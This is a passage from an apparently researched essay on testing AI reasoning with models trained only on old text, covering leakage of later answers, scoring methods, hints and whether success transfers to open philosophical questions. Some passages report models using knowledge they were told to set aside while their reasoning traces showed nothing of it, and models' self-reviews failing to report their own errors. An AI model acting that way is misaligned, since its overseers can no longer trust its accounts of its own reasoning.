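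Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after the model's cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones, while TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60. The results for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the decades.

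These results show that most of the later world is missing from the training text, but surprise is a poor way to check for a particular theorem. Part of the rise in surprise comes from new vocabulary. Kocur's largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words from after 1918 than for words of its own period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Gödel's result contains no such new words, so the sentence "No such system can prove its own consistency" would have fairly low surprise for a 1930 model whether or not the theorem had leaked into its training text.

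Asking a model directly about later events comes closer to what a tester needs to know. Luo and colleagues' recall test covered 1,744 events, including events after the models' cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could identify and date all of them, and it also graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail not given in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail. On events after the cutoff, the highest strict score was TypewriterLM's 0.1% (one event out of 1,168), and the highest relaxed score was talkie's 0.9% (about nine out of 1,025).

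Those numbers are low partly because the models recall little of their training text. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events at the same 6.2% rate as events from before its cutoff, then one recalled event suggests that its training text contains about 16 leaked events (1/0.062). This estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single event. It may well be too low, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than one from before the cutoff and would be harder to recall.

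A tester who asks a question only once can miss a leak. Talkie scored zero by the strict standard, even though it can name Roosevelt's laws and had correctly said in an earlier run of the same test that the New Deal began in 1933.

### Why famous items need their own check

A low average does not show that a famous item is clean, because books printed later mention famous results far more often than minor ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 later books have slipped into a training set and that one later book in 200 mentions Gödel's theorem. The chance that none of the 1,000 mentions it is

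(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If 1,000 later books slip into a model's training data, there is a 99% chance that none of them mentions a minor event that appears in only one later book in 100,000. Average leakage across hundreds of events can therefore be very low even if the few most famous ones have leaked. The items in a philosophical test are mostly famous, because people remember the disputes that ended clearly, so a low average doesn't show that their answers haven't leaked.

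Experiments with modern models support the same conclusion. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use nothing from after the start of 2023. The models did better on questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

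Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations mentioned nothing from after the imposed date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

Li and colleagues probably overstate the leakage, however. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions settled earlier, because a model's background knowledge is less out of date for the months just after its training ends. Comparing scores before and after a cutoff mixes this legitimate advantage with leakage. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, and the one with the later cutoff did better, but it would have had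 fresher background knowledge as well as some of the answers.

### What leakage does to a score

Suppose a share L of the items has leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it would get a share p of the others right by reasoning, its observed score is

L + (1 − L)p.

With 20% leakage, a model that is right half the time by its own reasoning scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. A tester who knows L can reverse the calculation:

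p = (observed score − L) / (1 − L).

If a model gets nine out of twelve items right and two of those nine had leaked, its score without the leaked items is seven out of ten, or 70% instead of 75%.

This correction assumes that the leaked items are about as hard for the model as the rest. Leakage of 20% raises a score of 50% to 70% if the model would have missed all the leaked items, but has no effect if it would have got them all right anyway. Zhang and Stadie's evidence suggests that leakage helps most on hard questions, where a right answer would otherwise be most impressive. They trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. With 64 documents per question, the most they tried, knowing the outcomes helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest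 fifth.

Partial leakage can be almost as bad as full leakage when testers score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Suppose a model with no leaked information gives a 30% probability to something that turned out to be true. Its score is 0.7² = 0.49. If a passing remark in a misdated book moves it halfway to certainty, it answers 65% and its score is 0.35² ≈ 0.12, which is three quarters lower. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the right answer lowers the score by a fraction w(2 − w). A single mention of "the failure of Hilbert's program" could move a model's answer this way without teaching it anything about Gödel's argument.

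### One answer gives away another

Testers can also contaminate their own test questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considers developers who train a model on questions from 1900 about what physicists would discover. They adjust it until it answers correctly about quantum mechanics, then ask whether there will be nuclear weapons. The training has already changed the model's beliefs about how matter behaves, so its answer about weapons is partly contaminated even though nobody mentioned them.

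The same thing would happen with philosophical items. If developers train a 1929 model to answer "no" to Hilbert's consistency question, it will become more likely to say that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of logic. It may also become more doubtful about unrelated ambitious projects. Developers can also leak the answer without changing the model's parameters. If they try twenty prompts on the consistency question and keep the one that produces "no", that prompt contains information about the answer and may tilt the model toward "no" on the next item.

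Putting the items in date order helps only partly. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who won the primaries before it. Sorting by date prevents this, but each new question is then only a short step beyond the last answer, so the model no longer practices looking far ahead. For a retrodiction test, it is better to keep related items together. If developers use one question about the limits of formal systems to improve their method, they should leave all the others on that topic out of the final test. With a dozen items, this rule soon leaves few to test on.

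### Which defenses work

Searching the training text for each item is the most useful precaution, but simple word searches flag some harmless documents and miss some contaminated ones. Kocur's collection had 331 documents containing the word "Hitler" before filtering and none afterward. Other suspicious words were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and one encyclopedia's "1989" was a scanning error for 1289. After settling his rules, Kocur read samples of the doubtful documents and found that the rules had missed a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920.

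For the Hilbert item, a tester would search for "Gödel", the spellings "Goedel" and "Godel", likely scanning errors, and phrases such as "cannot prove its own consistency". Someone should also read the passages about Hilbert in the training text, because a search for these terms would miss a phrase like "since those hopes collapsed". The search should cover the text before cleaning. Kocur's cleaning program removed lines made up mostly of numbers and symbols, including almost half of the four-digit numbers from 1919 to 2029, which could have helped to expose misdated documents.

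Decoy questions about outcomes that never happened can show whether a model falsely claims to remember results. A tester might ask about a 1933 proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. If the model says it remembers this proof as readily as it says it remembers Gödel's theorem, its claim to remember the theorem is weak evidence of a leak. The tester can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to a true outcome and a false one. But a model might assign the true outcome a higher probability because it reasons well, which is the ability being tested. Varying details that reasoning can't supply, such as the logician's name or the year of publication, is therefore a better check. A model guessing on five such pairs would pick the true version every time in only about 3% of trials. A model that doesn't pick the true version may still have been trained on the result, since it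 can learn the gist without the details.

Models with different cutoffs provide another check. Zhang and Stadie reason that legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there is a sign of leakage. They found such a drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious on a simpler before-and-after comparison, though they could have missed small effects. The method needs hundreds of dated questions, far more than philosophy can supply. A tester can still put one question to a series of historical models, but the models may share the same errors. If a library has misdated a 1955 logic book to 1905, the book will be in the training text of both the 1913 and 1929 models. Both may then answer "no" to Hilbert's question, and their agreement will look like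 consistent reasoning.

Answers to obscure questions are less likely to leak, since fewer later books mention them. Loeb's experiment on unfertilized sea urchin eggs is less likely to leak than Gödel's theorem. But old texts also contain little about obscure disputes, and a historical model with poor recall of its period may have little to reason from.

Before relying on any of these checks, a tester could try them on a planted leak. Zhang and Stadie found that even one document stating the outcome measurably improved a model's forecast. The tester could further train a copy of talkie on a few paragraphs about Gödel and see whether the recall questions and decoys distinguish it from the original. If the checks miss the planted leak, passing them is weak evidence that the original model has none.

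Before seeing the model's answers, testers should decide which items to exclude for suspected contamination. Otherwise, they can dismiss a correct answer as a leak or credit it as insight, depending on the result they want.

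## How the question is put and the answer scored

A model's score can be misleading even if its training text doesn't contain the later answer, because the score also depends on how the tester words the question, how much help the prompt gives and what counts as correct. Most practical experience with these choices comes from physics, where researchers have tested whether a model could repeat a famous discovery.

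### The 1911 challenge

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of general intelligence in AI. The test would train a large language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Drawing on a *Nature* report, the journalist 张 (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that several teams have since tried to get models trained on historical texts to rediscover later ideas, but that the models remain far from an Einstein-style breakthrough.

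One attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent AI researcher Michael Hla. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator.

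GPT-1900's most interesting reply was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light carries energy in separate packets. But the model usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

The reply about pulses is hard to score. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and a model trained on nineteenth-century books could have picked up the idea from discussions of his theory. Einstein's new claim was that a packet's energy depends on the light's color, by the formula E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. It follows that bluer light should knock out faster electrons, while brighter light of the same color should knock out more electrons but not faster ones. Under a scoring key that listed these consequences, the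 reply would earn partial credit at most, but a judge who only had to say whether it resembled Einstein's idea might give it full marks.

The tester should also report how many replies the model gave. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that a model that makes discoveries must also make false statements at a related rate. If a share γ of its plausible new statements is true, it will make

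γ / (1 − γ)

true statements for every false one. With γ at 10%, that is one discovery for every nine errors, so a striking sentence picked from hundreds of replies may mean little. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by counting only exact matches with chemical formulas and DNA changes that became known after their models' cutoffs. Philosophical questions rarely have answers that exact.

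Both physics tests also give away an important idea. Einstein realized in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and published the idea soon afterward. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore have learned it in training, and Hla put a version of it in his prompt. Some people think this insight was the hardest step.

### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot take that step. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and abduction (proposing an explanation for something surprising).

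Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because almost no data pointed toward it. Newton's theory fitted the measurements extremely well. Its one known failure was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it would have had to start from Einstein's new principles.

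That leaves abduction. In Zahavy's account, Einstein imagined what a person would experience inside a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Dropped objects would all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same phenomenon. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a model can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but denies that it can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words. He thinks AI would need simulated worlds in which it can act and see what happens.

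Zahavy concedes that a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even catch the mistake Einstein and Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. If Zahavy is right, a model could pass the 1911 test without making the leap he cares about.

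Several critics doubt that physical experience is necessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900 by working with formulas. They say he was reacting to a mathematical absurdity, classical theory's prediction of infinite radiation. That account is doubtful because Planck was also trying to explain new measurements, but he still didn't need anything like Einstein's imaginary elevator. Balani and Panda also report Zheng-Xin's objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911.

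Another critic they discuss, Farmer, argues that some abduction consists of recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, which a person can do from a diagram. This account fits Kurt Gödel's work better than the elevator example does, because Gödel saw without any physical sensations that statements about proofs could also be statements about numbers.

Balani and Panda think that current models lack the pressure Planck felt when his theory failed, because a model with fixed parameters faces no consequences for keeping a bad theory. But a tester can apply some of that pressure by telling the model that its usual answer is wrong, then check whether it finds a better one.

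### Leaving the obvious answer

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports a precise version of that test. In the simplest puzzle, some hidden objects lie between a start and an end. An operation rearranges the objects, and doing it twice puts them all back. The object that the start leads to never moves. Given only this, the natural answer is one hidden object. The researchers then add that the operation must move something and that there are at most three objects. The only solution is now three objects, with one staying put and two swapping places.

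Without the extra rules, three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they found the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials, while two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, almost never found it. So some models can abandon the natural answer and construct another. But the researchers supplied the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumption to give up.

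AI has also produced new mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that AI models also contributed to finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a case in which the equations of fluid flow break down after a finite time.

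The results in physics are less encouraging. Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two and put a question mark under the third, where they place general relativity. Still, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as debated, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from AI-generated hypotheses.

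Zahavy's claim about general relativity therefore still stands, in that no model has done anything comparable. It matters less for philosophical items, because Gödel, David Lewis and John Bell settled their questions by finding clever arguments from premises that people already accepted or could examine. That is much closer to what AI did with Erdős's conjecture. Zahavy himself says that he designed his proposal for the physical sciences and that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) addresses his question for mathematics and argues that none of induction, deduction and abduction alone explains where new mathematical content comes from. A strong model without knowledge of Gödel might therefore find his argument even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, though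 existing historical models are probably too weak to do so.

### Reasoning inside unfamiliar physics

A tester can also keep a strong modern model and change the world it has to reason about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gives everyday descriptions of what an observer would see in three worlds with different physics. In one, a push sets an object's speed directly (F = mv), so the object stops as soon as the push does. Another follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke naturally rises. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second.

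Each trial had four stages. The model inferred rules from 10 to 12 observations, rewrote them precisely, used them to predict new situations and then reviewed its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the text of earlier answers, so the model could not rely on hidden notes. To pass, the model had to get the first three stages entirely right. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organized.

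| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed depends on the push | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models failed in very different ways, which the totals don't show. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the content right in every trial and failed three times only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized. Without the requirement on how rules are written, the total would have been 9 of 15. Gemini usually reverted to ordinary physics, in which a push changes an object's speed gradually.

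In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Usually, the model had applied the decay to energy, which no observation mentioned. For example, a spring that swings 10 cm should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. If its energy shrinks by 1% per second instead, the swing shrinks only about half as fast, to about 6 cm, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing. A tester who asked only whether the swing would shrink would have missed the error.

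When a trial contained an error, the model's review of its own work failed to report it at least two-thirds of the time in each world. Asking a model to "check your reasoning" may therefore add little to a philosophical test.

The Aristotelian world is the closest of the three to a historical philosophical test, but models failed some trials there because the rules were strict. Zhang banned modern terms such as "inertia" and failed a model for mentioning a banned concept, even to set it aside. One statement counted against Claude was a promise not to silently bring in a standard-physics answer. Other lapses were more serious. Claude once predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, although Aristotle's physics holds that a vacuum is impossible. We can learn more from these results about modern models that have to suppress what they know than about historical models that never learned it.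 Each model also had only five trials in each world, and newer models may do better.

Zhang's procedure is still worth copying. Before collecting any answers, Zhang fixed the prompts and scoring rules in a file that nobody could change unnoticed. Two language models from different companies then judged every answer. If they disagreed in more than a quarter of cases, a person decided the disputed ones. Zhang found that a judge reliable in one world was not necessarily reliable in another, so anyone testing AI on philosophical questions should check the judges separately on logic, perception and biology.

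### Verdict, probability, argument or new idea

A tester can ask for four kinds of answer, and each reveals something different.

| Answer | Example question | What a good answer would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Can sugar ferment without living cells? | The model chose the correct side | Luck or a general bias can produce it |
| Probability | How likely is it that sugar can? | The model's confidence suits the evidence | Only many items can test this well |
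| Argument | Does Driesch's argument against machines work? | The model found the important consideration or flaw | Someone has to judge it |
| New idea | How could someone find out whether living cells are necessary? | The model can go beyond its sources | Success is rare and near-misses are hard to grade |

Verdicts are the easiest to score but the least informative, since even a model that always answers "no" can do well on famous disputes. But a tester who asks only for new ideas may get nothing from a weak historical model, so it makes sense to collect a verdict, a probability, an argument and any new ideas on each item. The tester should ask for the verdict and probability before the argument in some runs and after it in others, because writing out an argument may change the model's answers.

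A historical model may not be good at stating probabilities, because people attached percentages to opinions much less often in old prose than they do now. The tester could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. If 70 replies are "no", the tester can treat this as a 70% probability of "no", although it measures how consistent the model is. Another option is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two prepared answers. Shi and colleagues show that answer length can distort this comparison, because each extra token can lower an answer's total score. The natural answer scored higher in 174 of 180 comparisons when they added up the token scores, but in only 132 when they averaged them. Using the single words "yes" and "no" as the prepared answers avoids most of this problem.

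A model can also seem to reason badly when its reply is cut off by a length limit. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit for four models from 12,000 tokens to 18,000, the number of correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. A tester who compares a short prompt with one that asks for long reflection should make sure that the limit is high enough for the replies to both.

### Scoring a Molyneux forecast

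The Brier score works well for Molyneux's problem if the tester asks for several predictions. Suppose the tester asks two models with a 1900 cutoff how likely newly sighted patients are to choose the right shape at least 75% of the time, which is halfway between chance and a perfect score. The outcomes come from Held and colleagues' experiment, and the models' probabilities are invented.

| Task | Did patients reach 75%? | Model A's probability | Model A's score | Model B's probability | Model B's score |
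|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight to sight, within two days | Yes (92%) | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Touch to sight, within two days | No (58%) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Touch to sight, in the later retest | Yes (about 80%) | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.23 |

Lower scores are better, and a model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Model B answers as a confident follower of John Locke would. It scores almost perfectly on the famous question but only slightly better than 0.25 overall, because it gave too low a probability to patients learning as quickly as they did.

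If the threshold had been 85%, the answer for the retest would have been "no". A tester who knows the results can easily choose a threshold that favors one model, perhaps without meaning to. It would be safer to have each model divide its probability among several ranges, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and to use the same ranges for every task.

The Brier score has the advantage of rewarding honesty. Suppose a model believes that something has a probability q of being true but reports r instead. Its expected score is

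q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²,

which is lowest when r = q. Exaggerating can only make the expected score worse, and the same goes for hedging.

With so few items, however, an overconfident model can still score better by luck. Suppose each of a model's answers has a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 70% confidence each time, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it reports 95%, its expected score is about 0.27, which is worse. But on twelve independent questions, reporting 95% still gets the better score if no more than two answers are wrong, which happens about 25% of the time. A dozen Brier scores therefore can't reliably show which of two models has better judgment.

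### How much evidence and help to give

A tester can also give the model results from after the cutoff, one at a time, to see whether its probability changes by a sensible amount. For the fermentation question, the tester could ask the 1890 model for a probability, then describe Buchner's experiment with yeast juice and ask again. A good reasoner would become much more confident that fermentation doesn't require living cells, but would also notice that scraps of living material might remain in the juice. The tester could then ask what experiment would rule that out.

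In one format, the model asks for experiments and the tester answers with results that someone of the period could have obtained. For example, if the model suggests adding a substance that stops live yeast from working, the tester can tell it what happened when Buchner used toluene. This format would test the ability to ask the right question, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the main skill missing from AI in physics. But the tester can't answer a request for a good experiment that nobody ever did.

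Hints serve a different purpose. If every historical model fails to answer Hilbert's question with a sound argument, the tester learns nothing about which of them came closest. A series of hints can show how much help each one needs:

1. The tester asks whether elementary reasoning can prove mathematics consistent, and adds nothing else.
2. The tester adds a page of background written from sources published before the cutoff.
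3. The tester points out that proofs are lists of signs and asks whether numbers could stand for such lists.
4. The tester asks whether a statement about numbers could then also be a statement about what has a proof.
5. The tester supplies Gödel's first theorem and asks what follows for Hilbert's program.

The model's score is the number of the first step at which it gives a sound argument. The tester should run each step in its own conversation, so that a step can be repeated without the model's earlier mistakes in the context. If a new method of reasoning lets a model succeed at step 3 instead of step 5, the method has helped, even if the model's verdict was "no" all along.

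However, hints can supply most of the answer. The model that Zhao and colleagues tested recovered Strassen's method only with step-by-step hints, and Hla's elevator was also a very large hint. To find out whether a model is reasoning or just following the hints, the tester can write a second series of hints that points just as strongly to a wrong conclusion, such as that Hilbert's collaborators succeeded in proving consistency. If the model accepts both conclusions equally easily, it deserves little credit for the right one.

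A question's wording can also hint at the answer. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles and remove the field's technical terms, so that a modern model has fewer cues for recalling the answer, though it may still recognize Gödel's theorem when it is reworded this way. A historical model, by contrast, has no memory of the theorem, and it will understand the question better if the tester uses the technical terms of its period.

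### Right answers for bad reasons

Suppose two models with an 1890 cutoff both say that sugar can ferment without living cells. One argues that everything in nature is chemistry, and the other argues that earlier attempts to extract the enzyme probably all failed for the same reason. Both conclusions are correct, but only the second model used the evidence that made the question hard.

A wrong answer can also come from good reasoning. A model with a 1929 cutoff might give Hilbert's program a 65% chance of success because consistency proofs already existed for weaker systems and the remaining steps looked similar. If it also explains what could go wrong, it has arguably reasoned better than a model that answers "no" because great plans usually fail.

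Verdicts and reasons are better scored separately, because any choice of weights for a combined mark would be arbitrary. A low weight on reasons would reward lucky guesses, and a high weight would make the result depend mainly on the graders' taste. Separate scores also let the tester check whether answers with better-rated reasons are more often correct. Suppose graders rate the reasons good in 40 answers and poor in another 40. If 30 of the first group have the right verdict but only 20 of the second do, the ratings carry some information about truth. If both groups have about 25, the graders may only be rewarding good prose.

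This check works only if the verdict can't influence the graders. The tester can remove the verdict from each answer and use graders who don't know how the dispute ended, though such graders are much easier to find for the dispute about sea urchin eggs than for the one Gödel settled. Graders who do know the outcome should at least write down, before grading, which considerations deserve credit, including good arguments for the losing side.

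Fluent explanations call for particular caution. Balani and Panda cite an argument by Luciano Floridi and colleagues that a language model can imitate explanation because its training text contains many explanations. A historical model can copy the manner of a confident chemist even though it can't copy Buchner's explanation of fermentation. Asking the model to apply its explanation to a new case, as Zhang did, is a good way to find out whether it is doing more than imitating.

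### Whom to compare the model with

A score of nine out of twelve means little until the tester knows how others would have done. The obvious comparison is with the majority of experts at the time. A simple formula is

improvement = 1 − (model's Brier score / majority's Brier score).

If the model averages 0.18 and the majority would have averaged 0.24, the improvement is 25%. But nobody surveyed chemists about fermentation in 1890, so the tester has to estimate the majority view from books and articles, which overrepresent people with strong opinions.

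The tester can ask a historical model, "What do most physiologists believe about this?" and, in a separate conversation, "What is true?" If the two answers always agree, the model is probably repeating the majority view. Items on which the answers differ are the most informative, because they show whether the model departs from common opinion where that opinion was wrong.

The best thinkers of the day are a tougher standard, but it is hard to decide who they were. A tester who knows the outcome will tend to pick those who turned out to be right, such as Moritz Traube on fermentation and L. E. J. Brouwer on Hilbert's program. It would be fairer to choose people by their standing at the time, for example everyone who wrote a leading textbook or spoke at a particular congress. That rule would include Hilbert in 1928, even though he was wrong. A model that only matched such people on average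 would still be impressive.

A tester could also compare the model with people alive today, since many educated people have never heard of Buchner or of Held's experiment. The tester could give volunteers the same page of old evidence as the model, ask for probabilities and exclude anyone who recognizes the case. The volunteers would still have an advantage, because someone who has heard of enzymes in washing powder knows more than an average reader did in 1890.

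The modern model that answers as if it lived in the past is useful mainly as a check on the scoring. The tester can mix its answers with the historical model's and have graders score the reasoning without knowing which model wrote each answer. If the graders give the highest marks to arguments that the modern model built backward from a known answer, high marks don't show that a model could have found the answer by itself.

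### Whether anyone has run the philosophical test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retrodiction test on philosophical questions. The closest experiments each lack part of such a test. Hla used a historical model but asked about physics. Zhao and colleagues tested modern models on algorithms. Zhang took an Aristotelian world from the history of philosophy, but had the models reconstruct an old theory rather than settle an open dispute. David Freeborn asked modern models philosophers' own questions, but these have no settled answers to score against.

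A small trial is already possible. Talkie is available to download, and experts settled eight of the twelve candidate questions after its 1930 cutoff, including those about consistency proofs, newly sighted patients and voting rules. The correct answer to seven of the eight is "no", so the tester would have to add some closely related questions with the answer "yes". Talkie is too weak for its score to be much evidence about AI reasoning in general, but the trial could show whether graders agree, whether repeated answers are stable and which wordings the model interprets correctly. It would make sense to start by having talkie restate each question in its own words, because its answer isn't worth scoring if it has misread the question.

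## Whether success carries over to open questions

Suppose a method of reasoning does well on settled disputes, with clean models and fair scoring. A developer adds it to a current model and asks whether it would be wrong to create a mind that enjoys being a servant. Nobody can mark the reply, so the developer has to rely on success carrying over from settled questions to open ones. This step, called transfer, is the least tested in the plan.

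### The case for transfer

People seem to know some things that no test can confirm. Hardly anyone doubts that the universe is billions of years old, for example, though nobody could rule out by testing that it began five minutes ago with false traces of age. Bentham's Bulldog argues that such knowledge came from a general ability to reason. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for being right about metaphysics, but the reasoning ability it produced turned out to work on philosophical questions too. If that happened by accident in humans, developers who deliberately aim for good reasoning might do at least as well. Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

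The argument depends on people having philosophical knowledge, and some of the examples are weaker than others. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle is one third. In the puzzle, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely heads is. Many able philosophers say one half, so a skeptic can reasonably deny that anyone knows the answer yet. The claim that the universe is older than five minutes is harder to deny.

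Another of the essay's examples is that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, where the essay appeared, objected that people believe this because well-tested physics implies that nothing special happens to a star at that boundary, not because they worked it out by pure thought. But the objection also describes one way that success can carry over to open questions. People come to trust a theory by testing it, and can then use it to answer questions they can't test directly. In ethics, nobody has a well-tested theory from which the answers follow.

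The other half of the case compares sets of reasoning rules. If a model gets 70% of hard questions right in mathematics, forecasting and the history of science with one set, and 55% with another, someone who knows nothing else about the two should prefer the first for a question in ethics. It would be odd if the rules that work worse for weighing evidence and argument everywhere else worked better in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog says that the Carl plan, which picks the rules with the best record on verifiable questions, gets about as close to assurance as anyone can.

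A reader who already doubted that the same rules suit both kinds of question disputed that last claim. The reader argued that if verifiable and unverifiable fields differ in known ways, people can adjust for the differences instead of just extending a track record. Bentham's Bulldog conceded part of this and suggested also testing the systems on questions whose answers people are confident of but can't verify. The reader also wanted people to ask whether the rules themselves seem plausible, apart from their scores. The reader is surely right. If the highest-scoring rules included "prefer the shorter argument", a philosopher would want to know why that should lead to the truth in ethics, however well it had worked in chemistry.

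Many open questions also have checkable parts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes a newspaper article made up entirely of true statements that leaves its readers with a false impression. Researchers can test whether such an article is misleading by asking readers about something with a known answer, such as wheat production in Iowa, before and after they read it, and checking whether their answers get worse. The same method could partly settle a dispute about manipulation by AI. Researchers could measure whether a way of talking leaves people with false beliefs, though they would still have to decide whether it is wrong to flatter people into true ones.

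### Why settled questions may be a poor guide

Settled questions are a biased sample of philosophical questions, because each turned out to be answerable by experiment or proof. Starlight happened to carry information about what stars are made of, but there may be no comparable evidence on whether it is wrong to create a contented servant. A method that is excellent at predicting what evidence will eventually show could still be useless on questions that evidence will never settle.

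The best reply is that the settled questions did not look settleable at the time. Comte was sure, wrongly, that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, and a model trained only on text up to 1835 is in the same position. This reply works well for open questions that science will one day settle, since they differ from the test questions only in date. It is much weaker for questions that will never be settled, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones those are.

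A second objection is that disputes often end with an answer that none of the disputants had thought of. In 1781 nobody was arguing that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Driesch and his critics argued over whether a machine could rebuild a sea urchin's gut, and neither side had a worked-out account of how cells respond to chemical signals from their neighbors. On such items, a lucky guesser could outscore the best reasoner of the day. If today's open questions will end the same way, testing how well an AI chooses among today's answers measures the wrong skill.

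This objection doesn't apply to some items, because Lewis and Bell worked out their arguments from ideas that were already available. For the others, a tester can ask the model to divide its probability among the known positions and "something nobody has yet proposed". If a model regularly gives the last option 20% or 30%, and gives it more on the disputes that did end in a surprise, the same practice would be worth using on open questions.

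In ethics, good reasoning may not correct mistaken starting intuitions. Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Suppose ten people live in agony, with well-being of −100 each, and ten more people come into existence at −80. The average rises from −100 to −90, so this is an improvement by that standard. Most people find that absurd and reject the view. Someone who accepts the conclusion has different intuitions but has made no mistake in logic or arithmetic. Two models could therefore agree on Hilbert, yeast and the stars and still disagree about this case. Bentham's Bulldog points out that reflection may only make beliefs more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong if they rest on mistaken intuitions.

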